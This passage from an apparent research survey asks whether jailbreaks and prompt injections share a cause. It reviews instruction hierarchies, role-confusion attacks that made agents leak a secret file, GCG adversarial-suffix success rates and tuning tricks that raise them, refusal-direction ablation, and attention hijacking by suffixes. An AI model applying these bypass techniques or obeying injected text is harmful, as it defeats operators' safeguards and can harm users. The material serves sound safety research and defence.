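Developers, including OpenAI, have since trained models to follow the hierarchy and written it into their specifications. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each policy and instruction a level of authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels.

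### Separating instructions from data

Ranking is of little use if a model can't tell instructions meant for it from material to work on. A study of indirect injection cited in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that models struggle to make this distinction and often don't recognise that they should ignore instructions in outside material.

Researchers can measure the ability by placing the same short question either in the instructions or in the data. A model that separates the two will answer it in the first position and treat it as ordinary text in the second. The score is

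$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{questions answered as instructions but not as data}}{\text{questions answered as instructions}}$$

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions placed in its instructions, and answers 63 of those 90 when they appear in a document it should summarise. Its separation score is 27/90, or 30%. The questions are harmless, so refusal training does not affect the result.

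*ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. Models normally represent a word with the same input vector whether it comes from the user or from a web page, and only the markers around it differ. ASIDE rotates the vectors of all data tokens, so each word's vector shows whether it is data. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without safety training. The method needs software to label which text is data. That is simple for a retrieved web page, but a jailbreak arrives in the user's turn, where the model is supposed to find instructions.

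### The reply: one stream of tokens

Critics of this view argue that both attacks succeed because a chat model reads every speaker's text as one stream of tokens, and nothing in its architecture enforces the boundaries between speakers. They accept that the attacker's identity matters to a lawyer or a security team, but say the model has no way to detect it. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traces requests for forbidden content, attempts to extract private information and prompt injections to "the same root cause", which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction.

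Ye and colleagues provide evidence for a version of this claim. They trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training data placed the same web text inside each role's markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When the researchers labelled real user messages as tool output, the classifiers in four open models still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user. The role the models assigned apparently depended more on the text's style than on its label.

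An attack built on this weakness worked for both goals. Ye and colleagues added an argument that the request was allowed, written in the style of the model's own reasoning. In a chat, this got harmful answers to 17–52% of requests from three GPT-5 models and to over 80% from three other OpenAI models, which had almost never complied before. Similar text in a web page made agents upload a secret file. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style, success in the chat test fell from 61% to 10%.

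This is good evidence that attacks that imitate a trusted speaker share a cause. Ye and colleagues limit their claim about jailbreaks to those attacks, and leave open whether other kinds also depend on confusion about roles. The grandmother story is presented openly as the user's own message. A model that always identified the speaker correctly would ignore the planted email, but it would still need a separate reason to refuse the napalm recipe.

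### A shared cause with different fixes

The missing boundary could still contribute to both attacks even if a developer needs different fixes for each, and Willison's post comes close to this middle position. Many chat applications put safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them. GCG can defeat both refusals and defences against injection.

For injection, Willison favours fixes that restrict what the system can do after the model has been fooled. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he argues that an attacker can steal data only if an assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, although the assistant could still do other damage, such as deleting files.

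Willison earlier proposed using two models. One reads the untrusted emails but has no tools. The other has the tools but sees only a label for the first model's output, such as "summary 2", which it can tell the software to display. An instruction hidden in an email can corrupt the summary but can't reach the model that sends messages. Willison called this a terrible solution because it is awkward to build and rules out many useful features, but said it might be the best available at the time. TechRepublic's more recent *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends having ordinary code check each tool call against the user's permissions and requiring human approval for payments and data exports.

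None of this stops someone from getting a napalm recipe, because the harmful output is the reply itself and the person who would approve it is the attacker. However, the developer of an online service can limit that person's requests, watch for abuse or close their account, whereas someone who plants text in a web page may not have an account. The two attacks differ less when a user jailbreaks an agent to make it carry out a harmful action, because limits on the agent's tools then help against both.

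### What each position predicts

If jailbreaks and injections are one problem, training a model to resist optimised text for one goal should also help with the other. If they are separate, better refusals should not help against the friendly email, and tighter permissions should not help against the recipe. If the middle position is right, clearer boundaries between sources should greatly reduce injections. They should also reduce jailbreaks that imitate a trusted speaker or break a rule in the system prompt, but not those in which the user openly makes the request.

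Hierarchy training offers a first test of this view, because it teaches a model about the sources of instructions and not about harmful content. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues used no jailbreaks in training, yet robustness to them rose by over 30%. Some of that gain may come from a general suspicion of text that looks like a jailbreak, which would weaken the result as evidence for a single problem. The researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message, the highest rank, so the hierarchy gave the model no reason to reject them. The trained model also refused more harmless prompts that merely looked like jailbreaks.

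Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts, such as a system message that requires a certain word and a user who tries to prevent it. They left out jailbreaks because a program can't grade them objectively. After training, the model's score on OpenAI's internal injection test rose from 44% to 100% with no change to the system message. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, but for that test they wrote a safety policy into the system prompt, which turned each harmful request into a conflict between a higher-ranked instruction and a lower-ranked one. The result fits the middle position best, though it doesn't show how much the training would strengthen refusals without such a policy.

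## Does safety training make forbidden text harder to elicit?

One way to judge how much protection refusal training gives is to measure the effort an attacker needs to overcome it. If the training puts a real barrier around harmful text, an attacker should need more search steps or longer attack text to elicit a forbidden output than a harmless one of the same length and predictability, or should succeed less often with the same effort. On the general view, a refusal is another reply that the search has to displace, so a forbidden target should be harder to elicit only to the extent that training has made it less likely.

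### Toxic sentences and ordinary ones

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, directly compared how hard it is to elicit harmful and ordinary text. They collected 800 target sentences, 200 from each of four sources: the openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the openings of company emails, and the threats and insults in Zou and colleagues' set of harmful strings. For each target, GCG had 1,000 steps to find 20 attack tokens. These tokens were the user's entire message, and there was no system prompt. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the exact target sentence.

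| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |

Toxic sentences had the highest success rate on all four models, including the two Llama 2 models that Meta had trained extensively for safety. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, their success rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of Wikipedia sentences. With 200 sentences per source, the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point gap on Vicuna-13B could easily be due to chance.

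The gap also depends on what counts as a success. When Cherepanova and Zou accepted replies that were very close in meaning to the target, the success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat were 51% for Wikipedia text and 60% for toxic sentences. On Vicuna-13B, Wikipedia text had the higher rate, at 84% against 80%. The results support the claim that toxic sentences were no harder to force, but not that they are easier in general.

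### What the optimised text changes

The researchers also measured how expected each sentence was after a plain request to repeat it, and compared this with the optimised text. They label the figures as perplexities, but these must be logarithms. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so it can't be lower than 1, and several of the figures are. The paper's own formula for a target of $n$ tokens also defines the logarithm:

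$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_{<i})$$

A value of $L$ thus corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$ per token. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results were:

| Target | After a plain request | After optimised text | Reduction in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.90 (15% per token) | 0.60 (55%) | 1.30 |
| Headlines | 1.92 (15%) | 0.82 (44%) | 1.10 |
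| Emails | 2.30 (10%) | 1.02 (36%) | 1.28 |
| Toxic sentences | 2.50 (8%) | 0.48 (62%) | 2.02 |

After a plain request, toxic sentences were the least expected of the four kinds. The difference from Wikipedia was 0.6 per token, which adds up to 9 over a sentence of 15 tokens and makes the toxic sentence about 8,000 times less likely than the Wikipedia one. After optimised text, the difference was 0.12 per token in the other direction, which makes a toxic sentence of that length about six times more likely than one from Wikipedia.

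Llama-2-13B-Chat showed the same reversal. Vicuna did not, because even after a plain request its figures for toxic sentences were within the range for ordinary sentences. Safety training therefore probably made toxic sentences less likely in Llama 2's replies to a plain request, and the optimised text removed that effect.

The results from the plain request call for some caution, because the model also gave emails lower probabilities than Wikipedia sentences, although nothing about emails is forbidden. Even Wikipedia sentences got a typical probability of only 15% per token when the model just had to copy them, perhaps because it tends to start with a remark of its own.

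It is also unclear whether the averages for optimised text include failed attacks. If they don't, including them would probably increase the lead of toxic sentences, which had the fewest failures.

### Length and predictability

The sentences from the four sources differ in length as well as toxicity, and length strongly affects the success rate. For targets of up to 10 tokens, GCG succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and below 10%, respectively. Lengthening the attack text from 20 to 30 tokens raised the rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

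Cherepanova and Zou did not match the sources for sentence length, and a difference in length alone could produce a gap like the one they found. Suppose an attack works on 70% of short sentences and 10% of long ones, regardless of topic. It would then succeed 55% of the time on a source where three-quarters of the sentences are short, and 40% of the time on one where half are short.

Predictability could have a similar effect. The Wikipedia and toxic sentences were the most predictable on average and also the easiest to force, although there was no clear trend among individual sentences. When the targets were random strings of tokens, the success rate fell below 3%. Safety training doesn't forbid such strings, so improbability was a much greater obstacle here than toxicity.

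Bhargava and colleagues found that a single token's improbability had little effect on how hard it was to elicit, but in a random string the earlier tokens don't help make the later ones likely.

The attack texts seem to use the model's learned associations with each kind of writing. Those for Wikipedia sentences often contained pieces of the word "Wikipedia", even though the word never appeared in the targets. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens in an attack text came from the target. Removing or replacing one token broke over 70% of the successful texts, and removing their punctuation broke 97%. Even when a target is easy to force in an experiment, the attack may therefore work only if its text reaches the model unchanged.

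### Facts a model was trained to forget

A test with unlearning avoids the problem of unequal targets by using the same sentences on two versions of a model. Other researchers had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou tried to force 60 sentences about the books from both this version and the original. They succeeded with 66% of the sentences on the original and 36% on the fine-tuned version, so training can make particular text harder to elicit without making it impossible. The sentences were also less expected after fine-tuning, with an average figure of 4.28 instead of 3.19. If these figures are logarithms too, a typical token became about a third as likely.

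However, forcing a sentence does not prove that the model has retained the fact, because the attacker supplies the sentence. Some of the 60 were false, including one that gives Hermione a white cat called Snowy. The fine-tuning may also have made the model harder to steer in general. Testing both versions on unrelated sentences would show how much of the fall was specific to Harry Potter.

Refusal training could be tested the same way, by forcing the same harmful sentences from a model before and after that training. The comparison between toxic and ordinary sentences instead uses different target sentences on a model that has already had refusal training.

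### Repeating a sentence and answering a request

A larger difference between these experiments and a jailbreak is that someone who forces a model to write a threat already has the text, whereas someone who asks for dangerous instructions wants text they could not have written.

The prompts differ too. A jailbreak prompt still contains the harmful request, which makes a refusal more likely, whereas a string of twenty strange tokens contains no request the model could recognise as harmful. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may not work well on prompts so unlike its training data. Their results show that the training does not reliably keep toxic sentences out of the model's output, but they do not show how hard it is to get a harmful question answered.

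A prompt doesn't need strange tokens to make a model produce toxic sentences. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trained one language model to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in another. These prompts, written in ordinary language and at most 128 tokens long, got Llama-3.1-8B to produce harmful strings from Zou and colleagues' set at least 95% of the time. The paper scores harmful requests separately.

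### Attacks on models trained with preferences

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024; later retitled) provides the best evidence that safety training can make jailbreaks harder to find. The researchers studied 13 open models, six of which, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had safety training based on preferences between replies. Each search had up to 24 hours to find a single 20-token text that worked on 25 harmful requests, and the researchers ran three searches for each model or group of models. They measured how much the text raised the share of harmful replies, so requests that a model would have answered anyway did not count.

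In Meade and colleagues' test, three attack texts optimised directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the share of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of them produced no harmful replies. GCG had made the same model produce toxic sentences 42% of the time, but in that experiment each text had only one target and there was no system prompt. In Meade and colleagues' test, each text had to work on 25 requests, and the system prompt told the model not to give harmful content. The presence of a harmful request is therefore only one possible reason for the difference.

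Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to attack. The most informative of these is DistilLlama2-7B, which Meade and colleagues made by training the Llama 2 base model on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two models have the same base model, size and system prompt. Without an attack, DistilLlama2-7B gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests on average across five test sets, and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave none. Under attack, DistilLlama2-7B began to give harmful replies within the first few search steps, while Llama-2-7B-Chat took much longer and resisted more often.

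How often a model refuses ordinary harmful requests is therefore a poor predictor of how much effort an attack will take. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found the same mismatch in newer models. Of the three they tested, Qwen3-8B was the least likely to answer harmful requests without an attack but the most vulnerable when attacked.

Preference training may not be the only reason for Llama 2's resistance, since Meta's safety work was far more extensive than a round of imitation training. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of preference training in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*. They tested two versions of Zephyr-7B on 520 harmful requests. One had learned from examples, and the other was the same model with preference training added. They also tested another pair of models with the same base model but different training data.

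| Model and training | Without attack text | With attack text |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, examples only | 80% | 96% |
| Zephyr-7B, preferences added | 20% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, examples | 23% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, preferences | 14% | 7% |

These gaps are large, but the attack was weak. It used a genetic search, which combines and mutates candidate texts without using gradients, and the resulting text made both preference-trained models give harmful replies less often. The low rates therefore do not show how well these models would resist GCG.

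The prompts also included an instruction to start with an agreeable phrase if the model knew the answer. Without that instruction, the rates under attack were 54% for the first Zephyr model and 33% for the second, although the attack text for the second was twice as long. Preference training still helped, but much less.

Neither study tested harmless targets, so the training might make a model harder to steer towards any text, forbidden or not. Cherepanova and Zou's results allow a rough check. The success rate was 26 points lower on Llama-2-7B-Chat than on Vicuna-7B, both for toxic sentences and for Wikipedia text. Between the 13-billion-parameter models, the gap was 35 points for toxic sentences and 41 for Wikipedia text. Llama 2's extra resistance was therefore no greater for toxic text than for Wikipedia text, though the comparison is imperfect because this version of Vicuna was built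 on the older LLaMA models.

### The cost of attacking another model

Attacks that transfer take less computation, because one search can produce text that works on several models. Meade and colleagues repeated Zou and colleagues' searches on groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models, then tried the resulting texts on other models. The texts did not raise the share of harmful replies on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one of the Starling models. Texts optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. The researchers reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

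Attack texts also often failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference training for safety, so preference training does not explain every failure. On models trained only on examples, by contrast, attack texts also worked on new requests, including ones about hate speech and other subjects the search had not covered. An attacker can therefore reuse the results of one search for many requests to such models.

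Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, report more transfer from Llama-2-7B-Chat. With ordinary GCG, their attack texts succeeded 72% of the time on Qwen2-7B and 43% on GPT-3.5, but only 6% on Gemma-7B. These rates include any requests the models would have answered without an attack. The low figure for Gemma agrees with Meade and colleagues' results, but the other two show that safety training on the source model does not prevent transfer.

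### How much GCG's own results vary

Differences between models are harder to interpret because GCG's results are unstable. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list five published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B with requests from the same dataset: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. They suggest randomness in the search as the likely reason. A benchmark in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has even lower rates for Llama 2, between 2% and 6% depending on the source of the requests.

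Small technical choices can also have large effects. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that Llama 2 begins every reply with a token for a blank space, which does not show in the text. If the target output omits this token, the search wastes effort suppressing it. GCG's success rate after 250 steps was 91% with the token correctly placed and 63% without it.

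How an attacker divides up the steps also matters. Xiao and colleagues replaced one run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30, then continued the four most promising for another 50 steps each. The total was still 500, but GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Part of the gain came from better rules for choosing which texts to continue and which to use at the end.

A low success rate may therefore come from a short or unlucky search. In *The Geometry of Refusal*, Ratnakar and Vats (2026) report that GCG succeeded 5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 45% on Qwen-2.5-7B, and they attribute the low Llama rate to modern safety training. But they stopped after 100 steps. With 250 steps, Beyer and colleagues succeeded 71% to 85% of the time on the same Llama model across several reasonable set-ups, and 47% without a system prompt. Beyer and colleagues used different requests and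 counted an attack as successful if the text from any step worked, which makes success easier. Even so, their results make it hard to read the 5% as evidence of a strong barrier.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that papers report how far an attack's best result exceeds its average across all tested settings. Comparisons within one experiment are the most useful for judging whether safety training makes forbidden text harder to elicit. One misplaced blank changed the success rate by 28 points, almost twice the gap between toxic and Wikipedia sentences on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Such an error would probably affect both kinds of target if the same researchers tested them with the same code.

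### A fairer comparison

A test that isolates the effect of refusal training would use harmful and harmless targets on the same model before and after the training. If $C$ is the number of search steps an attack typically needs, the extra cost of forbidden text is

$$\big(C^{\text{after}}_{\text{harmful}} - C^{\text{before}}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \big(C^{\text{after}}_{\text{harmless}} - C^{\text{before}}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

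Suppose harmful and harmless targets both take 100 steps to elicit before safety training. Afterwards, harmful targets take 300 steps and harmless ones take 250. The training has added 200 steps for harmful text, but 150 of those come from a general resistance to being steered, and only 50 are specific to harm.

The forbidden and harmless targets would need to be equally long and equally predictable before safety training. To resemble a jailbreak, the prompt should also contain a request, and the harmless target should be a reply that the model would not normally give. The test should include a baseline of repeated requests without attack text, because these can succeed with little effort. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating harmful requests unchanged several times gave a success rate of 100% under keyword matching and 50% under a stricter judge.

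No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used this full design. The closest is a small check by Beyer and colleagues, who asked various models for a harmless blog post about a software library and measured each model's loss on an opening that began "Sure, here's a blog post". The loss differed widely between models and was extremely high for several with additional safety training, probably because the examples of harmful replies in that training had similar openings.

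The check used a single request and no attack, but it shows how a measure of an attack's difficulty can mislead. Finding a prompt that produces this opening would be hard on those models even when the user wants nothing forbidden. Some of the apparent protection may therefore apply only to a familiar phrase, and an attacker can choose a different one, as in *AdvPrefix*.

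## Do attacks on refusal and attacks with other goals work the same way inside the model?

To find out whether jailbreaks and other optimised attacks work for the same reason, researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. Success rates can't answer this question, because two attacks can succeed equally often by acting on different parts of a model. The activations include a vector for each token. Every layer updates these vectors, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The vector of the last token in the prompt determines the first token of the reply, so anything that makes the model open with a refusal has to affect that vector.

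### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(\text{harmful}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a(\text{harmless}_j)$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector at one layer and at one token near the end of the prompt. To find out whether this direction controls refusals, the researchers changed the activations while the model was running. With $\hat r$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they removed it or added it as follows:

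$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r \qquad\text{or}\qquad a' = a + \alpha\,\hat r$$

In a two-dimensional toy model with $\hat r = (1, 0)$, removing the direction $\hat r$ from an activation of (5, 2) gives (0, 2). Adding $3\hat r$ to the original activation gives (8, 2).

The researchers found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. This is causal evidence that the direction can control refusals, but it does not show that attack text works by changing the same direction, or that no other direction matters.

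### Recognising harm and refusing

The formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, but a safety-trained model also refuses most of the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, so the direction may combine a signal that the request is harmful with a signal to decline it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts a model refused with prompts it didn't, which puts more weight on the decision to refuse.

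*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a separate refusal direction in the template tokens that follow it. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions differ most in the late layers.

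Prefills are the clearest case of a model answering a request that it represents as harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a simple classifier to detect harm from the model's vector at the last token of the prompt. With a short agreeable prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The classifier gave the requests that the model now answered an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1. A prefill cannot change that score, because it comes after the prompt and each token's vector depends only on the tokens up to that point. But the high score shows that the model already represented these requests as harmful, so its compliance was not due to missing the harm.

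Kwon then added the harm direction back at different points in the reply. Adding it over the first half restored refusals on 42% of requests, about as many as adding it throughout, while adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. In a similar test, a random direction restored about 14%, so some of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model.

Another of Kwon's experiments suggests that this weakness is mostly general rather than specific to refusals, at least for prefills and in the small models tested. Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill in a base model without safety training. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Since a base model has no trained refusal to overcome, Kwon concludes that prefills work mainly through the ordinary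 tendency to continue a text as it began. A small effect specific to safety training remained.

Attacks that change the prompt can also act earlier. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that several kinds of successful jailbreak lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it covered. Adding that signal to harmless questions also caused refusals, so it may include part of the refusal signal. This makes it hard to say whether the jailbreaks kept the model from recognising the harm or only weakened its response to it.

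### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), found that many directions can control refusal, not just the one computed from averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, any positive combination of which controlled refusals.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, which matters for attacks with other goals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 categories of prompt. The categories included several kinds of unsafe request, as well as incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. The directions were far from identical, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

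Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The way they declined depended on the direction, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly.

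These results suggest that the different kinds of refusal share a control, and that each kind also has its own additions. If a model also uses the shared control when it follows an operator's instruction to keep a system prompt secret, then attack text that leaks the prompt may work partly like a jailbreak. This is a guess, because none of the 11 categories covers an operator's secrets. The explanation is less plausible for attacks that force a model to output a number sequence, since the model has no particular reason to refuse.

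### How suffixes move activations

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of how attack text changes these activations, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models (Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat), they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 attempts per model.

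For each attempt, they measured how the suffix moved the activation at the end of the instruction. The *suffix push* is the fall in the component along the refusal direction. The *orthogonal shift* is the distance moved in all the directions perpendicular to it. If $a$ is the activation for the request alone and $a_s$ the activation with the suffix,

$$\text{push} = a\cdot\hat r - a_s\cdot\hat r, \qquad \text{shift} = \big\lVert (a_s - (a_s\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r) - (a - (a\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r) \big\rVert$$

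In the toy model, where $\hat r = (1, 0)$, suppose the request alone gives the activation (5, 2). A suffix that moves this to (1, 5) has a push of 4 and an orthogonal shift of 3. A suffix that moves it to (5, 8) changes the activation more overall, with an orthogonal shift of 6, but has no push because the refusal component stays at 5.

Ball and colleagues estimated how each measure affects the odds that a suffix works on a new request, controlling for the others. The table shows their coefficients converted into the factor by which those odds change when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

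| Model | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Refusal component of the request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | × 21 | × 1.3 | × 0.28 |
| Vicuna-13B | × 32 | × 0.46 | × 0.008 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | × 37 | × 0.76 | × 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | × 2.9 | × 1.7 | × 0.84 (not significant) |

A factor of 21 would turn a 1% chance of success into about 17.5%. Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own activation of the refusal direction mattered more. A larger orthogonal shift, considered by itself, went with more success on all four models. Once the researchers accounted for push, the effect of shift was smaller on three of the models, and on Vicuna and Llama 2 it was negative. Suffixes that disturb the activations a lot probably tend to produce both a large push and a large shift, so shift by itself partly reflects push.

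When a suffix made for one request was tried on another, similarity in meaning between the two requests accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and for almost none on Vicuna. This fits the view that these suffixes act more on refusal, which the requests have in common, than on the requests' subjects.

However, the measurement comes just before the reply, when the model may already be close to answering. A low refusal component could be a result of the attack's success as easily as a cause of it. To test for a causal effect, Ball and colleagues added a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. The average success rate across 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below the original rate at the two strongest settings. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, in a test with far fewer suffixes. These gains are small, and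 the best of several settings tends to look good partly by chance.

### Attention just before the reply

A suffix could reduce the refusal signal by stopping information about the request from reaching the end of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues saw signs of this for one suffix on one model, where attention moved from the request to the suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested the idea on Gemma2-2B with 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful requests.

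In a test of 1,000 successful jailbreaks, researchers stopped one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix. The template tokens between the user's message and the reply mattered most. When these could not attend to the suffix, nearly every jailbreak failed, even if the software forced the reply to begin with "Sure". With a full affirmative prefill, the same block still defeated most attacks for most suffixes.

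The suffix therefore does more than make an agreeable opening likely. Many of the suffixes also made prefills more effective. This helps explain why GCG still succeeded more often than prefills after Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, although they used a different model.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. In each pair, they copied what attention had added at the template tokens in the successful attack into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed.

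To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, they defined a dominance score. In a given layer, let $y$ be everything attention adds to the last template token, and let $y_T$ be the part that comes from a piece of text $T$. The score is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the pieces add up to 1. If the request contributes (1, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 4), the total is (4, 4). The request then has a score of 4/32, or 0.125, and the suffix has 28/32, or 0.875.

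GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, which included random words, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. In successful attacks, the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. The link held even among attempts that ended in refusal, so the success of the attacks does not fully explain it.

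Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened these links by cutting the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. On test sets where GCG had succeeded about 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on general tests fell by at most about two percentage points.

These findings are compatible with those of Ball and colleagues. If the last tokens before the reply take in little information from the request, they carry little evidence of harm, and the refusal component should fall. Ben-Tov and colleagues do not establish how the contributions they measured relate to the directions other researchers have found.

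One of the hand-written suffixes in their comparison demanded a harmless greeting, but it also matters that none of the GCG suffixes had a goal other than jailbreaking, which is the most important case for attacks with other goals. The high dominance could therefore come from the search, the goal or both. Testing GCG suffixes that force harmless sentences would help separate these explanations.

### Attack prefixes and attack suffixes

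If capturing attention at the end of the prompt were essential, moving the attack text to the beginning should make GCG much weaker. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, optimised prefixes and suffixes for the same 100 harmful requests on five open models. With each text in the position for which they had optimised it, the success rates were:

| Model | Attack prefix | Attack suffix |
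|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |
| Average | 52% | 56% |

Neither position is better in general, although the 23-point gap on Mistral is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Some texts also worked in the position they were not optimised for. When Eddoubi and colleagues tried the prefix text at both ends of requests to Vicuna, it worked on 99% of them. Suffixes made on Llama-2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna when placed at the end, and on 73% when success in either position counted. Part of such an increase comes from having a second try.

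Eddoubi and colleagues measured how much the reply's tokens attended to the request and to the attack text in successful attacks. When the attack text was a suffix, the later layers attended more to the attack text, as in earlier work. When it was a prefix, most layers attended more to the request, even though the model answered it. The pattern was similar across the five models. Early layers attended to the prefix more than later layers did, but this did not always reverse the overall result.

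This counts against the idea that every GCG attack works by drawing attention away from the request. It does not contradict the findings of Ben-Tov and colleagues, who studied suffixes and used a different measurement. They looked at the template tokens before the reply, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues looked at the reply itself. An attention weight also measures only how strongly one token draws on another, and a token with a large weight can still contribute a small vector.

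The difference between the two positions may arise because a token's vector can take in information only from earlier tokens. A suffix can't change the vectors of the request before it, so it has to compete with them for influence on later tokens. A prefix can change the vector of every word in the request, and might therefore influence the reply even if the reply attends mostly to the request. Neither study tested this. One could do so by stopping the request's tokens from attending to the prefix, or by measuring the harm signal at the request's last word with and without the prefix.

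### Traces of attacks with other goals

The closest counterpart for an attack on truthfulness is in Hu and colleagues' study of prefixes that make a retrieval program choose the wrong passage. They used causal tracing on GPT-J, a base model, corrupting its activations and then restoring them one at a time to find which ones carry the information it needs. For a question about Nobel laureates, restoring the attention and the later processing at the laureate's name had a visible effect only without the prefix.

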